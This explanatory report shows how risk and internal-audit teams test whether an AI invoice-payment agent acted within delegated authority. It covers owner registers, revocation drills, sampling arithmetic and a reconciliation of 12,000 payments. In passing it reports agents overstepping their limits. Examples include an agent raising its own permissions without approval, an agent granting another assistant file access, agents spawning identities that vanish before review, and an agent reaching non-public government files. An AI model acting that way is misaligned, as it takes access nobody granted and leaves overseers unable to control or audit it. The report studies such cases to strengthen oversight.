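The last column supports the case for new rules, because none of these texts requires a company to keep a record of its agent's actions that is not written by the agent's operator. The grant column also supports it, because where a rule covers permission at all, it generally concerns access to a system rather than authority over the payments.

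The existing audit standards are easier to defend once the records exist. AS 1105 already gives an auditor grounds to prefer the bank's statement, reject a vague approval and investigate a mismatch. A new list of mandatory fields would not improve on that or reveal a payment that nobody logged. The most useful new rule would probably be a short one that requires the named second writer that Zhao suggests and requires a company to record each grant of authority before the agent starts work. Companies can adopt this rule in their policies now, and customers can write it into contracts.

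## How second-line risk functions test the claim

If a company requires a record of every grant of authority before its agent starts work, the second line (the company's risk and compliance functions) is responsible for deciding what counts as a proper record, rejecting grants that lack one and noticing when people stop following the rule. Internal audit normally stays out of this work because it would later have to give an independent opinion on its own decisions. Internal auditors also test at intervals, whereas a risk function can check every agent every week.

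For the invoice agent, the company's standard might require a current employee with enough spending authority who has accepted the role in writing. When the head of accounts payable proposes a limit of 10,000 euros, the risk function challenges it before anyone switches on the bank connection. It might find that 98% of last year's invoices were under 4,000 euros. A limit of 4,000 would cut the largest possible loss on a single wrong payment by 60% and leave about 49 payments a month for a person to approve. The head of accounts payable can still argue for 10,000, but her reasons will then be on record.

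### Sponsors and owners in Microsoft's directory

Many companies manage staff logins in Microsoft Entra, a directory that can now also hold agents' identities. Microsoft calls the accountable person the "sponsor" and uses "owner" for a technical administrator.

| Microsoft's term | Role | Required? | Can stop the agent? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sponsor | Answers for the agent's purpose and decides whether the company still needs it | Yes | Yes, but cannot restart it |
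| Owner | Manages its settings and credentials | No | Yes, and can restart it |
| Manager | Has the agent as a "report" in the organisation chart and can request access for its user account | No | No |

An earlier version of Microsoft's documentation listed restarting agents among the sponsor's powers. *Agent Owners Sponsors Managers* (2026), from Entra Diff, a site that tracks changes to the documentation, records the correction.

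A risk function that exported the "owner" field would get a list of engineers, with many blanks. The sponsor field is the right one to export, but it can be filled in for every agent and still not meet the company's standard. If nobody names a sponsor, the user who creates the agent usually becomes one, so a developer could be the invoice agent's sponsor without having chosen the role. Microsoft also accepts outside guests and groups as sponsors, and every member of a sponsoring group has the sponsor's rights. The field doesn't show whether the sponsor is allowed to approve a payment.

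### Reconciling the register

*Control 3.1 — Verification & Testing Playbook* and its companion, *Verification & Testing*, are open playbooks that turn these checks into test scripts for Microsoft's systems. A practitioner wrote them for financial firms, and they are not a standard from Microsoft or a regulator. They sort agents into three zones, from personal agents in zone 1 to the most tightly controlled in zone 3, and set thresholds that each company should recalibrate.

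The scripts test whether the register is complete before they test whether its entries are accurate, because an agent missing from the register will also be missing from every later report. The reconciliation works as follows:

1. Export the list of agents from every system that might hold one. The playbook uses up to six sources, including the directory, the administrators' consoles and the audit log. One console displays at most 500 agents, so a larger company that relied on the screen would miss the rest.
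2. Combine the exports and match them to the register by permanent identifier, since display names change.
3. List the agents that appear only in the exports, and separately those that appear only in the register.
4. Calculate the match rate, which is the number of agents in both divided by the number in the exports.
5. Open a ticket for every unregistered agent.

Suppose a company has 340 agent identities in its directory and 310 entries in its register, with 295 in both. To keep the example simple, the directory is the only export.

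match rate = 295 / 340 = 86.8%

The playbook sets a minimum of 95% in zone 1, 99% in zone 2 and 99.5% in zone 3, so the company fails in any zone. If its risk function divided by the 310 register entries instead, it would get 95.2% and appear to pass in zone 1. If it searched the directory only for agents it had already matched to the register, it would get 100%, a mistake the playbook calls "reconciliation theater".

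| Result | What it proves | What it leaves open | What to do next |
|---|---|---|---|
| 45 identities only in the directory | The register is incomplete | Whether they are 45 separate agents, and whether anyone authorised them | Check what each can reach and when it last signed in; suspend those that can move money until an owner comes forward |
| 15 entries only in the register | The entries match no identity in the directory | Whether the agent has retired, never started or runs under another login | Ask the team, then search the access logs for the agent's activity |
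| 20 of the 295 name an owner who has left | These agents have no current owner on record | What they did after the owner left | Appoint a successor, who must accept the role and review the grant; list the agent's actions since the departure |
| The other 275 | Each has an identity, an entry and an owner who still works there | Whether the owner accepted the role and had the authority to make the grant | Compare the owner with the acceptance record and the authority matrix |

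Adding the 45 to the register would bring the match rate to 100% the same afternoon, but late entries don't authorise earlier actions. The risk function should therefore record the date each owner accepted the role.

The 15 entries could include the riskiest agents. An agent that uses a clerk's login, for example, has no identity of its own for the directory to list. In the Cloud Security Alliance survey that Baron reports in *Who owns AI agent access?* (Help Net Security, 2026), 43% of organisations use shared or generic service accounts for agents, and 31% let agents run under a person's identity. Only 36% give an agent its own identity.

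Comparing the register with the directory would not find an agent that is missing from the register and uses a clerk's password. The risk function therefore also needs the access logs of the systems that agents use. Microsoft provides a filter for agents in its sign-in logs, but it would miss this agent too. A pattern of activity might still reveal it, such as 60 payments from the clerk's account in one minute at three in the morning.

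### Checking owners against staff records

The playbook looks up each named owner in the directory and classifies the account as active, disabled, a guest or not found. An active account does not prove that the owner still has authority. The IT department may close a leaver's account late, and a head of accounts payable who has moved to marketing still has an active account but no longer has authority over supplier payments. The risk function should therefore check the owners against the personnel department's list of leavers and movers, and then against the authority matrix.

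The playbook allows 30 days to replace a departed owner in zone 1, 14 days in zone 2 and five business days in zone 3. Its stricter companion requires the company to process a departure within four hours in zone 3, where each agent must also have a second person as backup sponsor. In the companion's sample failure, a loan agent's sponsor left on 31 March 2026. The test on 15 April found that the agent still listed the departed sponsor and had no backup.

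Sources disagree on what Microsoft Entra does when an agent's sponsor leaves the company. Microsoft's guide for administrators describes an automatic transfer to the sponsor's manager. Another Microsoft page lists the transfer as a task that an administrator adds to a workflow, and the consultancy Simform says Entra does not act on a disabled sponsor account by itself. The risk function can find out what happens at its own company by creating a test agent with a test account as its sponsor, then processing that account as a leaver.

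An agent may have nobody watching it even after its sponsorship transfers successfully. Microsoft's *Configure Lifecycle Workflows for Sponsor Mover/Leaver Scenarios* warns that without these workflows, sponsorship passes to the sponsor's manager, but nobody notifies the manager. The register then lists a current employee who may not know the agent exists.

The companion playbook's script could miss this case. As published, it searches the current list of agents for any still assigned to the departed sponsor. If sponsorship has already moved, the script finds none and skips the remaining checks. It would catch an agent left with the departed sponsor, but would miss a transfer that went to the wrong person or that nobody announced. To catch those, the tester needs a list of sponsors saved before the departure and a record that each new sponsor accepted.

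### How common are agents without owners?

The best non-vendor figure for 2026 comes from the ISACA (2026) poll, which asked who would be ultimately responsible if an AI system caused harm. Of the respondents, 20% did not know, 28% named the board or executives, and 18% named the head of IT or technology. The question was about organisations and covered all AI systems, so it does not measure the share of agents without an owner.

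Vendors' surveys address the subject more directly but disagree widely. In Ivanti's *Scaling AI in IT Operations* (2026), a survey of 1,500 IT professionals at organisations with at least 500 staff, 85% said every agent and workflow had an accountable owner, but only 42% said accountability was clear. Ivanti, which sells IT management software, describes the same 85% in its press release as those with "AI policies or oversight mechanisms in place", a much weaker claim. IT Brief UK reports a survey by another vendor, Gravitee, in which just 7% of organisations had named a single person accountable for their agents' behaviour. The 85% and 7% figures could both be true, since a company may have an owner for each agent but nobody in charge of them all.

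Agents can also remain in place after they are no longer needed. In the Cloud Security Alliance survey paid for by Token Security, only 21% of respondents had a formal process for retiring agents. None of these surveys compared a register with a directory, so a company will get better evidence by reconciling its own register with its directory.

### Comparing permissions granted, needed and used

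A Cloud Security Alliance survey also found that agents had exceeded their intended permissions at 53% of organisations (*More Than Half of Organizations Experience AI Agent Scope Violations*, 2026). Zenity, which sells security software for agents, commissioned the survey.

To look for excess access, the risk function compares the permissions an agent holds with those its task requires and those it has used. The owner should list what the task requires before seeing the usage figures, or she may simply justify whatever the agent already does. A check of the invoice agent might produce these results:

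| Permission held | Needed? | Uses in 90 days | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Create supplier payments | Yes | 7,350 | Keep |
| Edit the supplier list | No | 0 | Remove |
| Read the finance team's mailbox | No | 212 | Remove, and find out what the agent read |
| Export the year-end payment file | Yes, in January | 0 | Remove now and grant again for January |

A tool that only flagged unused permissions would miss the mailbox and might permanently remove the year-end export. Usage figures therefore can't replace a written statement of the task.

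The comparison has to cover the agent's effective permissions, including those it inherits. In Microsoft's system, companies create agents from a template called a blueprint. Under one setting, any permission an administrator later adds to the blueprint passes automatically to every agent made from it. The invoice agent could therefore gain access in May even though nobody had changed its own entry or asked its owner.

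The companion playbook tests for another way that agents can get access without approval. Agents in zone 3 may receive access only through approved packages, so the script looks for any group membership or role that someone assigned directly. In the playbook's sample failure, someone had added the loan agent directly to a group for credit models.

Goli (2026) adds in *Five Questions Security Teams Must Be Able to Answer* that a policy of least privilege does not prove that an agent had least privilege when an incident occurred. The risk function should save a dated copy of each agent's effective permissions at every check and whenever they change. Otherwise, an auditor who asks in December about a payment in March will find only December's permissions.

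### Recertifying grants

Recertification means someone reviews a grant and either renews it or lets it end. The companion playbook requires this every quarter in zone 3 and once a year in zone 2. Each decision needs a named reviewer and a time, and the system denies access if nobody answers. In the playbook's sample review of 47 decisions, reviewers approved 41 and refused five, and one lapsed because nobody had reviewed it.

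Renewal by default is worse evidence of authority than denial by default, because the grant would continue for years after the last person who understood it had left. Denial by default could stop an important agent while its owner is on holiday, but a deputy and an early reminder can deal with that.

The review achieves nothing unless the access ends. The playbook allows 24 hours to remove an expired grant, and its example of a failure is a grant that still worked after 372 hours, more than two weeks. Testers should therefore try to use an expired grant as well as check its status in the console.

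The companion playbook requires each renewal to have a business reason and signatures from the sponsor and the access package owner. The script accepts any reason of at least 50 characters that includes a listed term such as "customer" or "product", so "The customer product team needs this agent to continue" would pass for almost any agent. Software can confirm only that someone entered a reason, so a person has to read at least a sample of them.

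In May 2026, Microsoft staff said that companies still did periodic reviews of agents manually (Microsoft, 2026). According to Entra Diff's *Microsoft Entra Agent ID*, Microsoft has since documented a preview of policies that require sponsors to reconfirm agents periodically and can trigger action if a sponsor doesn't.

### Rehearsing revocation

In the ISACA poll, 32% of respondents believed they could halt an AI system within 60 minutes of a security incident, and 7% thought it would take longer. A rehearsal measures how long it actually takes. For example, the risk function might ask the head of accounts payable at two in the afternoon, without warning, to stop the invoice agent.

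| Time | Event | Where the evidence comes from |
|---|---|---|
| 14:00 | The risk function gives the order | Its own message |
| 14:05 | She disables the agent's identity | Directory audit log |
| 14:06 | The directory refuses the agent a new token | Sign-in log |
| 14:15 | The bank accepts a last payment, made with a token issued earlier | Bank record |
| 14:16 | The bank refuses the next payment | Bank record |
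| 14:40 | The team confirms that no payment is still waiting in a queue | Payment system and bank |

The team might report a stop time of one minute, from the click to the first refused token. But the company's money is at risk for 15 minutes, from the order to the last payment the bank accepted. At its normal rate of about 14 payments an hour, the agent would make three or four payments in that time, worth at most 40,000 euros, though a malfunctioning agent might work much faster.

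Goli recommends a tested procedure that halts the agent, revokes its credentials and cancels queued actions. The test should also check whether sub-agents stop and whether any old bank password still works. An owner, as Microsoft defines the role, or an administrator must also be available, because the sponsor cannot switch the agent back on.

Microsoft lets administrators disable a single agent, a blueprint and all the agents made from it, or every agent in the company. It warns that the widest option can make existing agents fail and lead teams to use less transparent identities. Most companies should rehearse the narrower options on live agents at a quiet time and try the widest one in a test environment.

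A rehearsal starts when someone gives the order, so it does not measure how long the company takes to notice a problem. Goli gives two examples from 2026. The UK AI Security Institute's monitoring detected suspicious traffic from an agent under test, and its team contained the incident within an hour. An OpenAI agent gained access to non-public files on an Australian government portal on 18 June, but the agency, Services Australia, received no notice until 10 September, 12 weeks later.

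### Watching risk indicators

Between these tests, the risk function tracks a few metrics that should prompt action when they cross a limit. A good value on any of them can be misleading.

| Indicator | How to calculate it | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Agents without a confirmed owner | Unregistered agents plus those whose owner has left, divided by all known agents | It falls if a team enters any name |
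| Grants past their review date | Grants that still work after the date on which someone should have reviewed them | It falls if an administrator extends all the dates |
| Time to replace an owner | Days from a departure to the successor's acceptance | It looks short if the company counts an automatic transfer as acceptance |
| Idle agents with live access | Agents with no activity for a set period that can still sign in | It includes agents that work only at year end |
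| Slowest stop | The longest time from order to last action in recent rehearsals | It omits agents that nobody has rehearsed stopping |

In the worked reconciliation, the first indicator is (45 + 20) / 340, or 19%, if none of the unregistered agents has a confirmed owner. This percentage may rise when the risk function gets better at finding unregistered agents, so a manager with a target to reduce it has a reason not to look for them. The company should track the number of newly discovered agents separately and investigate any rise.

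Entra Diff describes a Microsoft preview policy for idle agents that notifies owners after 60 days, disables the agent after 90 and deletes it after 455. Disabling an idle agent limits the harm it can do, but the company should first export any records it would need to show who authorised the agent's earlier actions.

### Where the tests are weak

Owners may sign attestations without reading them. To discourage this, the risk function could ask an owner to type the agent's payment limit from memory or from her own files, instead of ticking a box beside a pre-filled figure. It could also add an agent she does not own to her quarterly list. If she confirms that agent too, her other confirmations are poor evidence.

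The second line also depends heavily on data from the teams it is checking. Under the main playbook, three different people sign each cycle of tests: the keeper of the register, the AI governance lead and a compliance officer. The governance lead repeats at least one test from each group, but uses the files that the keeper of the register collected. If an export omitted 20 agents, the repeated test would give the same wrong answer, and the playbook's hash of each file would not reveal the gap. It would be better for the governance lead to run a fresh export using a read-only account.

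Even a test run in good faith can return a clean result because it examined nothing. The playbooks' *Troubleshooting* guide has entries for access reviews that left out agents, searches for ownerless agents that came back empty, and leaver workflows that never ran. The risk function can check for this by creating a harmless test agent with an overdue review and an owner who has left. If the next report doesn't list that agent, any counts of zero in the report are unreliable.

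A risk function that designed a control is also badly placed to judge it. In the companion playbook, the AI governance lead runs the daily sponsor test, keeps the list of expected agents and countersigns the quarterly results. If she decided that a group could serve as a sponsor, every agent with a group in the sponsor field would pass her test, even if no member of the group had looked at the agent for months. Someone outside her function has to check whether the standard itself is right.

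## How internal audit tests the claim

Internal audit is well placed to judge the company's standard for agents because it did not write that standard. Suppose its auditors start work on the invoice agent in July 2026. They choose the period from 1 February to 30 June, for which the bank's file lists 12,000 payments from the agent's account. Zhao's method identifies the records they need. It does not cover sampling, the size of error that matters or the auditor's own independence, so the auditors have to follow ordinary audit practice on those points.

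### Agreeing the claim and the decision rule

Before anyone examines the logs, the auditors and the accounts payable department write down the claim: "Every payment that the invoice agent made from 1 February to 30 June 2026 was within a valid grant from the head of accounts payable." They adopt Zhao's three verdicts, so a single payment that the agent made without a valid grant would contradict the claim.

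They also agree on details that could decide a case later. The limit of 10,000 euros includes tax, and a payment's time is when the bank received the instruction. A grant ends when the person who gave it leaves her post. Another company might reasonably decide that a grant belongs to the post and passes to the next holder, so the department has to choose an interpretation before it sees the payments.

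The General Services Administration, a US federal agency, and its inspector general disagreed over how to read a policy in an audit of software robots, which copy data and fill in forms by following fixed steps. GSA OIG's *GSA Should Strengthen the Security of Its Robotic Process Automation Program* (2024) reports that 55 of the 56 people who had run the agency's retired robots kept their access beyond the 14 days that its policy allowed. The agency replied that the policy gave 14 days for notifying account managers and did not require removing access in that time. Some people kept their access for almost ten months, which is too long on any sensible reading, but the count might have been lower under the agency's reading.

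The agency also changed its rules during the audit. Its policy had required the people who ran the robots to review activity logs weekly, but nobody had given them access to the logs. In February 2023 the agency deleted this requirement and two others it had not met. An auditor who tested the whole period against the new policy would have found no fault with the missing reviews. The auditors of the invoice agent therefore save a copy of the policy that applied on each date.

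### Walking through one payment

The auditors next follow a single payment from start to finish to learn which systems keep which records. They pick one for 4,150 euros, made on 10 March.

1. The supplier's invoice matches a purchase order.
2. The agent log records the match, and then a payment instruction at 11:20 with the token's identifier.
3. The authorization server's log links that token to a grant that the head of accounts payable approved on 30 January.
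4. The authority matrix confirms that she could approve payments of up to 10,000 euros.
5. The supplier list, as it stood on 10 March, contains the supplier and its account number.
6. The bank's file lists 4,150 euros to that account at 11:21.

Auditors can read the grant, which is inspection, and work out again whether the payment was within its limits, which is re-performance. They can also trace payments from the bank's file back to the grants to find any that nobody authorised, and from the agent log forward to the bank to find logged payments that never took place.

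The auditors can't tell from one payment whether the other 11,999 followed the same path, but they can learn things the paperwork omits by watching staff at work. Here, they notice that two clerks send urgent payments through an old bank login that the agent's machine can also use.

In a similar case at the US Department of Housing and Urban Development (HUD), a user opened a part of the robot system that the department's access list did not assign to that person. This happened during a demonstration for the HUD Office of Inspector General's *HUD's Robotic Process Automation Program Was Not Efficient or Effective* (2023). An earlier list had also left out five users' permission to change data. Evaluators who only read the lists would have missed these discrepancies.

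### Testing the design with payments that should fail

*Addressing Control Gaps in Agentic AI Governance* (Kale, 2026) describes the controls that companies with agents are likely to have, such as human approval before high-impact actions, activity logs and role-based access. The auditors read the company's procedures for gaps in controls like these, then try to get past the controls. They run these negative tests in a copy of the payment system with invented suppliers and a simulated bank.

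| Test | What should happen | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Pay 9,990 euros to an approved supplier | Payment | Payment |
| Pay 10,010 euros to the same supplier | Refusal | Refusal |
| Pay 9,000 euros to an unlisted supplier | Refusal | Refusal |
| Send two payments of 4,000 euros at once with 5,000 left in the month | One refusal | One refusal |
| Pay after the owner revokes the grant | Refusal | Refusal |
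| Pay after the personnel system records that the owner has left | Refusal | Payment |
| Request a grant without an end date | Refusal | Refusal |
| Pay from the agent's machine with the old bank login | Refusal | Payment |

The first test checks that the copy works at all. If it were switched off, it would carry out none of the actions in the other seven tests, and the auditors might mistake that for good control.

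The two unexpected payments result from design faults. Revocation works, but nothing triggers it when an owner leaves. The agent can also use the old login to reach the bank without a grant.

The Government of Canada's *Follow-up audit on the testing of Delegation of Authority* re-examined two kinds of fault in the controls on people's payment authority. Auditors had reported both in 2015 in a department's accounting system, SAP. Some clerks could open the finance module directly and approve travel claims on their managers' behalf, bypassing the normal approval steps. The system also accepted signing authorities when the validity date for the holder's training was blank. The follow-up auditors confirmed from design and implementation documents that staff could no longer leave the date blank. Trying to save a record with a blank date would have given better evidence and taken a few minutes.

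Before the first test, the auditors confirm that the copy cannot reach the real bank. This needs checking because a test environment can be misconfigured, as happened in Anthropic's cybersecurity tests, where the models gained access to the internet. The auditors also compare the copy's settings with those of the live system, because a refusal in the copy is evidence about the live system only if the settings match. HUD OIG reports that differences between the development and live environments caused significant problems for some robots, and that one robot did its real work in an environment meant only for development and testing.

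The settings may also have been different in March, so the auditors still have to test the payments themselves.

### A test for each part of the claim

To find out whether the controls worked throughout the five months, the auditors need at least one test for each of the six parts of the claim.

| Part | Test | Record and its writer | What counts as failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. The registered agent acted | Compare the model, tools and approval settings in each run with the versions in the register | Run records (harness); release history (deployment system) | A payment by a version that nobody registered |
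| 2. The owner was current, had the authority and accepted the role | Check her dates in post, her spending limit and her acceptance | Staff records (personnel); authority matrix (finance); signed acceptance (owner) | A day without a current owner, a grant above her limit, or no acceptance |
| 3. The owner made the grant | Read every grant and ask her about a few | Grant log (authorization server) | An engineer or an agent approved the grant |
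| 4. The grant covered the payment | Recheck the supplier, the amount and the monthly total | Payments file (bank); dated supplier lists (purchasing) | A payment outside the list or above a limit |
| 5. The grant was in force | Compare the time of payment with the grant's start and end | Payments file (bank); grant log (authorization server); leaving dates (personnel) | A payment before the grant began or after it ended |
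| 6. The records are complete | Match the bank's file and the agent log in both directions | Payments file (bank); agent log (harness) | A payment that appears in only one of them |

The first test partly depends on the harness's own records. The auditors can strengthen it by checking the release history for changes that the run records don't reflect.

For the third part, the auditors search the grant log for approvals that did not come from a person. Nirupam Samanta, an identity management specialist who writes for ISACA, gives a hypothetical example of an agent that raises its own permissions for 30 minutes. The log entry reads "Permission temporarily elevated to complete task", with no ticket or human approval. In another example, an agent gives a new AI assistant access to files and explains that the task required it. Samanta wants logs to record agents' reasons and the options they rejected.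 That could help auditors find the cause of an error, but an agent's reason for needing access is not evidence that anyone permitted it.

Samanta also describes an agent that creates hundreds of software components, each with its own identity, which disappear before the company's tools can review them. An auditor who listed the identities on 30 June would find none of them. The first test therefore has to use both the current list and the record of when each identity began and ended.

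### How much a sample can show

Auditors often test a sample because checking every item by hand would take too long. Gupta (2026) points out in *Continuous Authorization for Autonomous Agent Ecosystem* that agents act continuously rather than in separate sessions, so the natural item to sample here is the payment.

Suppose a fraction p of the payments are exceptions, meaning that they fail a test. The chance that one random payment passes is 1 − p, and the chance that n random payments all pass is about (1 − p)ⁿ. If 5% were exceptions, the chance of drawing 59 payments without finding one would be

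0.95⁵⁹ = 0.0485

or just under 5%. An auditor who tests 59 random payments and finds no exceptions can therefore say with 95% confidence that the exception rate is below 5%. To say the same of a 1% rate takes 299 payments, because 0.99²⁹⁹ = 0.0495.

Among 12,000 payments, an upper limit of 5% allows for up to 600 errors, and a limit of 1% allows for up to 120. If the auditor finds one exception among the 59 sampled payments, the upper limit rises from 5% to about 7.8%. To tolerate one exception and still conclude that the rate is below 5%, the auditor has to plan a sample of 93.

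Rare exceptions will probably escape a sample altogether. If 12 of the 12,000 payments are exceptions, one payment in a thousand, the chance that a random sample of 60 misses all of them is about

0.999⁶⁰ = 0.94

To have a 95% chance of finding at least one, the auditors would have to test about 2,650 payments.

The arithmetic works only if every payment has the same chance of selection. If the auditors drew the sample from the agent log, a payment missing from the log could never be selected. Canada's 2015 audit recommended that the department draw its samples from a complete population. The follow-up recorded this as done based on interviews and a revised plan, which are weaker evidence than comparing the list used for sampling with the accounts.

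Auditors may also choose items by judgment, such as the days around the owner's departure. This is often a better way to find problems, but it doesn't support an estimate for the untested items. GSA OIG chose 20 of 119 active robots by judgment and stated that it could not project the results to all the systems that robots used. It examined the access data for all 24 retired robots.

*ISACA Revamps IT Audit Framework* (Bramwell, 2026) reports that ISACA updated its guideline on audit sampling in 2026 to reflect methods that rely more on data and technology. For the invoice agent, it is better to test every payment with software than only a sample, because the claim is about every payment and software can compare the bank's records with the authorization server's.

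### Reconciling all 12,000 payments

The auditors ask the bank to send them the payments file directly, for every account the agent could reach. A Pentagon finance official quoted by DefenseScoop called a complete list like this a "full universe of transactions" and said the department needed one to achieve its audit goals.

The software matches each bank payment to a single entry in the agent log, then to a token and a grant. It checks the supplier, amount and time against the limits in force at that moment. Most of the work is preparing the data, because the bank may record times in a different time zone, combine several invoices in one transfer or list a returned payment twice.

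| Result | Payments | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Matches a valid grant | 11,988 | Complies |
| Made after the owner left, under a grant that nobody revoked | 7 | Breach |
| Exceeds the limit of 10,000 euros | 3 | Breach |
| Absent from the agent log | 2 | Undecided |
| Total | 12,000 | |

The auditors also check in the other direction, and match 11,998 of the 12,029 payment instructions in the agent log to a payment in the bank's file. The bank refused the other 31. The auditors then add up the payments for each month. The highest total is 4.93 million euros, which is within the monthly ceiling of 5 million even with the two undecided payments included.

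Some audit departments now give such work to AI. In an IIA article, John Romano describes tools that compare invoices with purchase orders and check that the signatures and approvals are appropriate. Auditors could use one of these tools to read scanned invoices, but ordinary code is better for comparing amounts and times because it gives the same answer on every run. They can test either tool by adding 20 false payments to a copy of the data and counting how many it finds.

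### Evaluating the exceptions

The auditors first check each of the 12 exceptions for errors in the data and then look for its cause. The IIA's Standards require them to work with management to identify the root cause where possible, and to assess the effect and significance of each finding.

The head of accounts payable left on Friday 29 May. On Monday 1 June, the agent started work at 9:00 and made seven payments, worth 13,400 euros, under the old grant before her successor approved a new one at 9:30. The invoices were genuine and the company owed the money. The cause is the design fault that the negative test revealed, and the company was lucky that the agent worked under the ended grant for only half an hour. If the successor had taken a month to approve a new one, the agent would have made about 2,400 payments under the old grant. The seven payments are breaches under the agreed rule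 even if the successor approves them afterwards.

The three payments over the limit were for 10,480, 11,900 and 12,350 euros. They went out between 27 and 30 March, while an engineer had the limit check switched off to clear a backlog. The check refused a payment of 10,010 euros in the test copy, which points to a failure of operation rather than design. The company's change records contain no approval from the owner for switching it off.

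The two payments missing from the log, for 2,300 and 3,150 euros, went to a caterer that is not on the approved list. The bank's file shows that whoever sent them used the old login. If the agent sent them, they are two more breaches. If a clerk did, the claim about the agent doesn't cover them, and they may be proper. The clerks don't remember the payments, but that is weak evidence that the agent sent them. The bank's record of which computer sent the instructions would have settled the question, but the bank has deleted it.

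The ten confirmed breaches total 48,130 euros, about 0.2% of the 24 million that left the account, but they contradict the claim about "every payment". The company could still truthfully tell a customer that at least 11,988 of the 12,000 payments had a valid grant. That is a good record, and the statement is more informative than the original claim.

### Wording the finding

The IIA's Standards call for findings that are short, in plain language and clear about the difference between what should have happened and what did. The auditors might write:

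> The company states that every payment by the invoice agent from 1 February to 30 June was within a valid grant. This is wrong for 10 of the 12,000 payments in the bank's file, and the records do not show who made two others. The ten breaches all paid genuine invoices, for a total of 48,130 euros. The agent made three payments above its limit of 10,000 euros between 27 and 30 March, while an engineer had the limit check switched off. It made the other seven on 1 June, after its owner had left and before her successor approved a new grant. The two payments of unknown origin went to a caterer, for a total of 5,450 euros, and are missing from the agent log. The agent or a clerk could have sent them, because both can use the same bank login. The design also has two weaknesses. Nothing ends an agent's grant when its owner leaves, and the old bank login lets the agent pay without a grant.

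The headline "Twelve unauthorised payments" would be shorter, but the auditor would be blaming the agent for two payments that a clerk may have made. "The agent bypassed its controls" would be worse, because an engineer switched off the limit check and nobody revoked the old grant. If the headline were "control weaknesses exist around agent access", readers could not tell whether any money had been paid without permission.

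Separating the three kinds of problem also helps the company assign the repairs. The engineering manager has to explain the four days in March. The finance department has to close the shared login and ask the bank to keep its connection records longer. Personnel and the team that runs the authorization server have to connect their systems so that an employee's departure ends the grant. This last repair would be necessary even if the agent had made no payments on the morning of 1 June.

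Removing excessive access does not show whether anyone misused it earlier. In the Canadian case, about 80 employees had excessive access to the accounting system from April to September 2015. Management removed the access and pointed out that audit trails were available, but the security team never reviewed them. The Government of Canada's auditors warned that someone could have made improper transactions in those months, yet they marked the recommendation as fully implemented. For the invoice agent, the auditors should ask the company to close the old login and search earlier months for payments made through it.

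If management disputes a finding, the IIA allows both sides to attach a formal statement to the report. The auditors' overall conclusion must also acknowledge the processes that work, which here include the check on suppliers, revocation and the monthly ceiling.

### When the auditors can rely on the second line

The company's risk function has already reconciled the register of agents and rehearsed revocation, so repeating all of that work would waste time. IIA Standard 9.5 requires the head of internal audit to coordinate with other reviewers inside and outside the company and to consider relying on their work. When internal audit relies on that work, it must document why, and it remains responsible for its own conclusions.

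The IIA suggests considering the other reviewers' conflicts of interest, reporting lines, experience and methods, and whether good evidence supports their findings. By these criteria, the auditors have good reason to rely on the revocation rehearsal, because the time of the last payment comes from the bank. They could read the bank's record themselves and accept the result. They have less reason to rely on the register reconciliation, because the lists came from the teams under review, so they should repeat part of it with a fresh export. If the results differ, they should repeat the whole test.

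The date of the risk function's work also matters. If the function confirmed in April that every agent had a current owner, it was right about the invoice agent at the time. But that confirmation is not evidence about 1 June, so the auditors still have to check the weeks after the confirmation.

### Independence, skill and access

An internal auditor who helped to set up the agent's limits last year is a poor choice to judge them now. The same problem can arise when staff from other departments join internal audit temporarily. The IIA values their knowledge but warns that they may be less objective. For example, a former member of the accounts payable team could explain how the department handles invoices while someone else evaluates the exceptions.

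Internal auditors can also lose independence if the agent's team runs the database query, because that team then decides what the auditors see. GSA OIG used access-removal data from the programme under audit. It judged the data sufficiently reliable after interviews and system demonstrations, although it found that the removal records were incomplete and conflicting. Both judgments can be right, because imperfect records may be enough to show that people kept access for months. But such records would be a weak basis for deciding whether seven payments took place before or after 9:30.

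Few auditors have both of the skills the engagement needs, which are reading tokens and server logs and knowing how spending authority passes between people. The IIA lists several ways to fill a gap, including training, a guest auditor from another department and an outside specialist. It has also produced questionnaires to go with its AI auditing framework, according to IIA Belgium's *IIA AI Knowledge Center* (2026). These help with planning but do not replace tests.

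Access takes longest to arrange. The auditors need read-only access to the live systems and the bank's consent to send files directly. If a supplier runs the agent, the contract must give the auditors a right to its logs. They should make these requests before the period begins, because they cannot recover a record that nobody kept. When HUD OIG examined the housing department's robots, the system could store central logs but was not doing so, and neither the officials nor the contractor who administered it had noticed.

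### What public auditors have tested so far

None of the public audits described here tested whether an AI agent had authority to spend money. The closest examples concern software robots and the systems they used. HUD OIG found that one robot logged in to a database with a machine's identity, although the department's guidelines required it to use the credentials of the staff member who started it. As a result, the database's records did not readily identify the person behind each search.

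Thirteen developers had built the General Services Administration's 24 retired robots, and the programme's director said the agency had not removed any developer's access to them. The director explained that when the programme began, nobody had considered how to retire a robot. GSA OIG's page for the report lists four of its seven recommendations as open.

A more recent audit covers AI but addresses a different question. ExecutiveGov reports that USDA OIG's *Cybersecurity of Artificial Intelligence Technology at USDA* (2026) found that 73 of the US Department of Agriculture's 82 AI uses had no authorization to operate, which is a security approval for a system. Such an approval would not show who had delegated authority to an agent. The finding is still relevant to how auditors choose what to test, because a list of approved systems would have left out almost nine in ten of the department's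 AI uses.

Companies seldom publish internal audits, so some may already have tested an agent's authority in private. The profession's training material suggests that many have not started. The IIA's *Agentic AI* (2026), a June webinar, was partly for auditors who had no work on agents in that year's audit plan.
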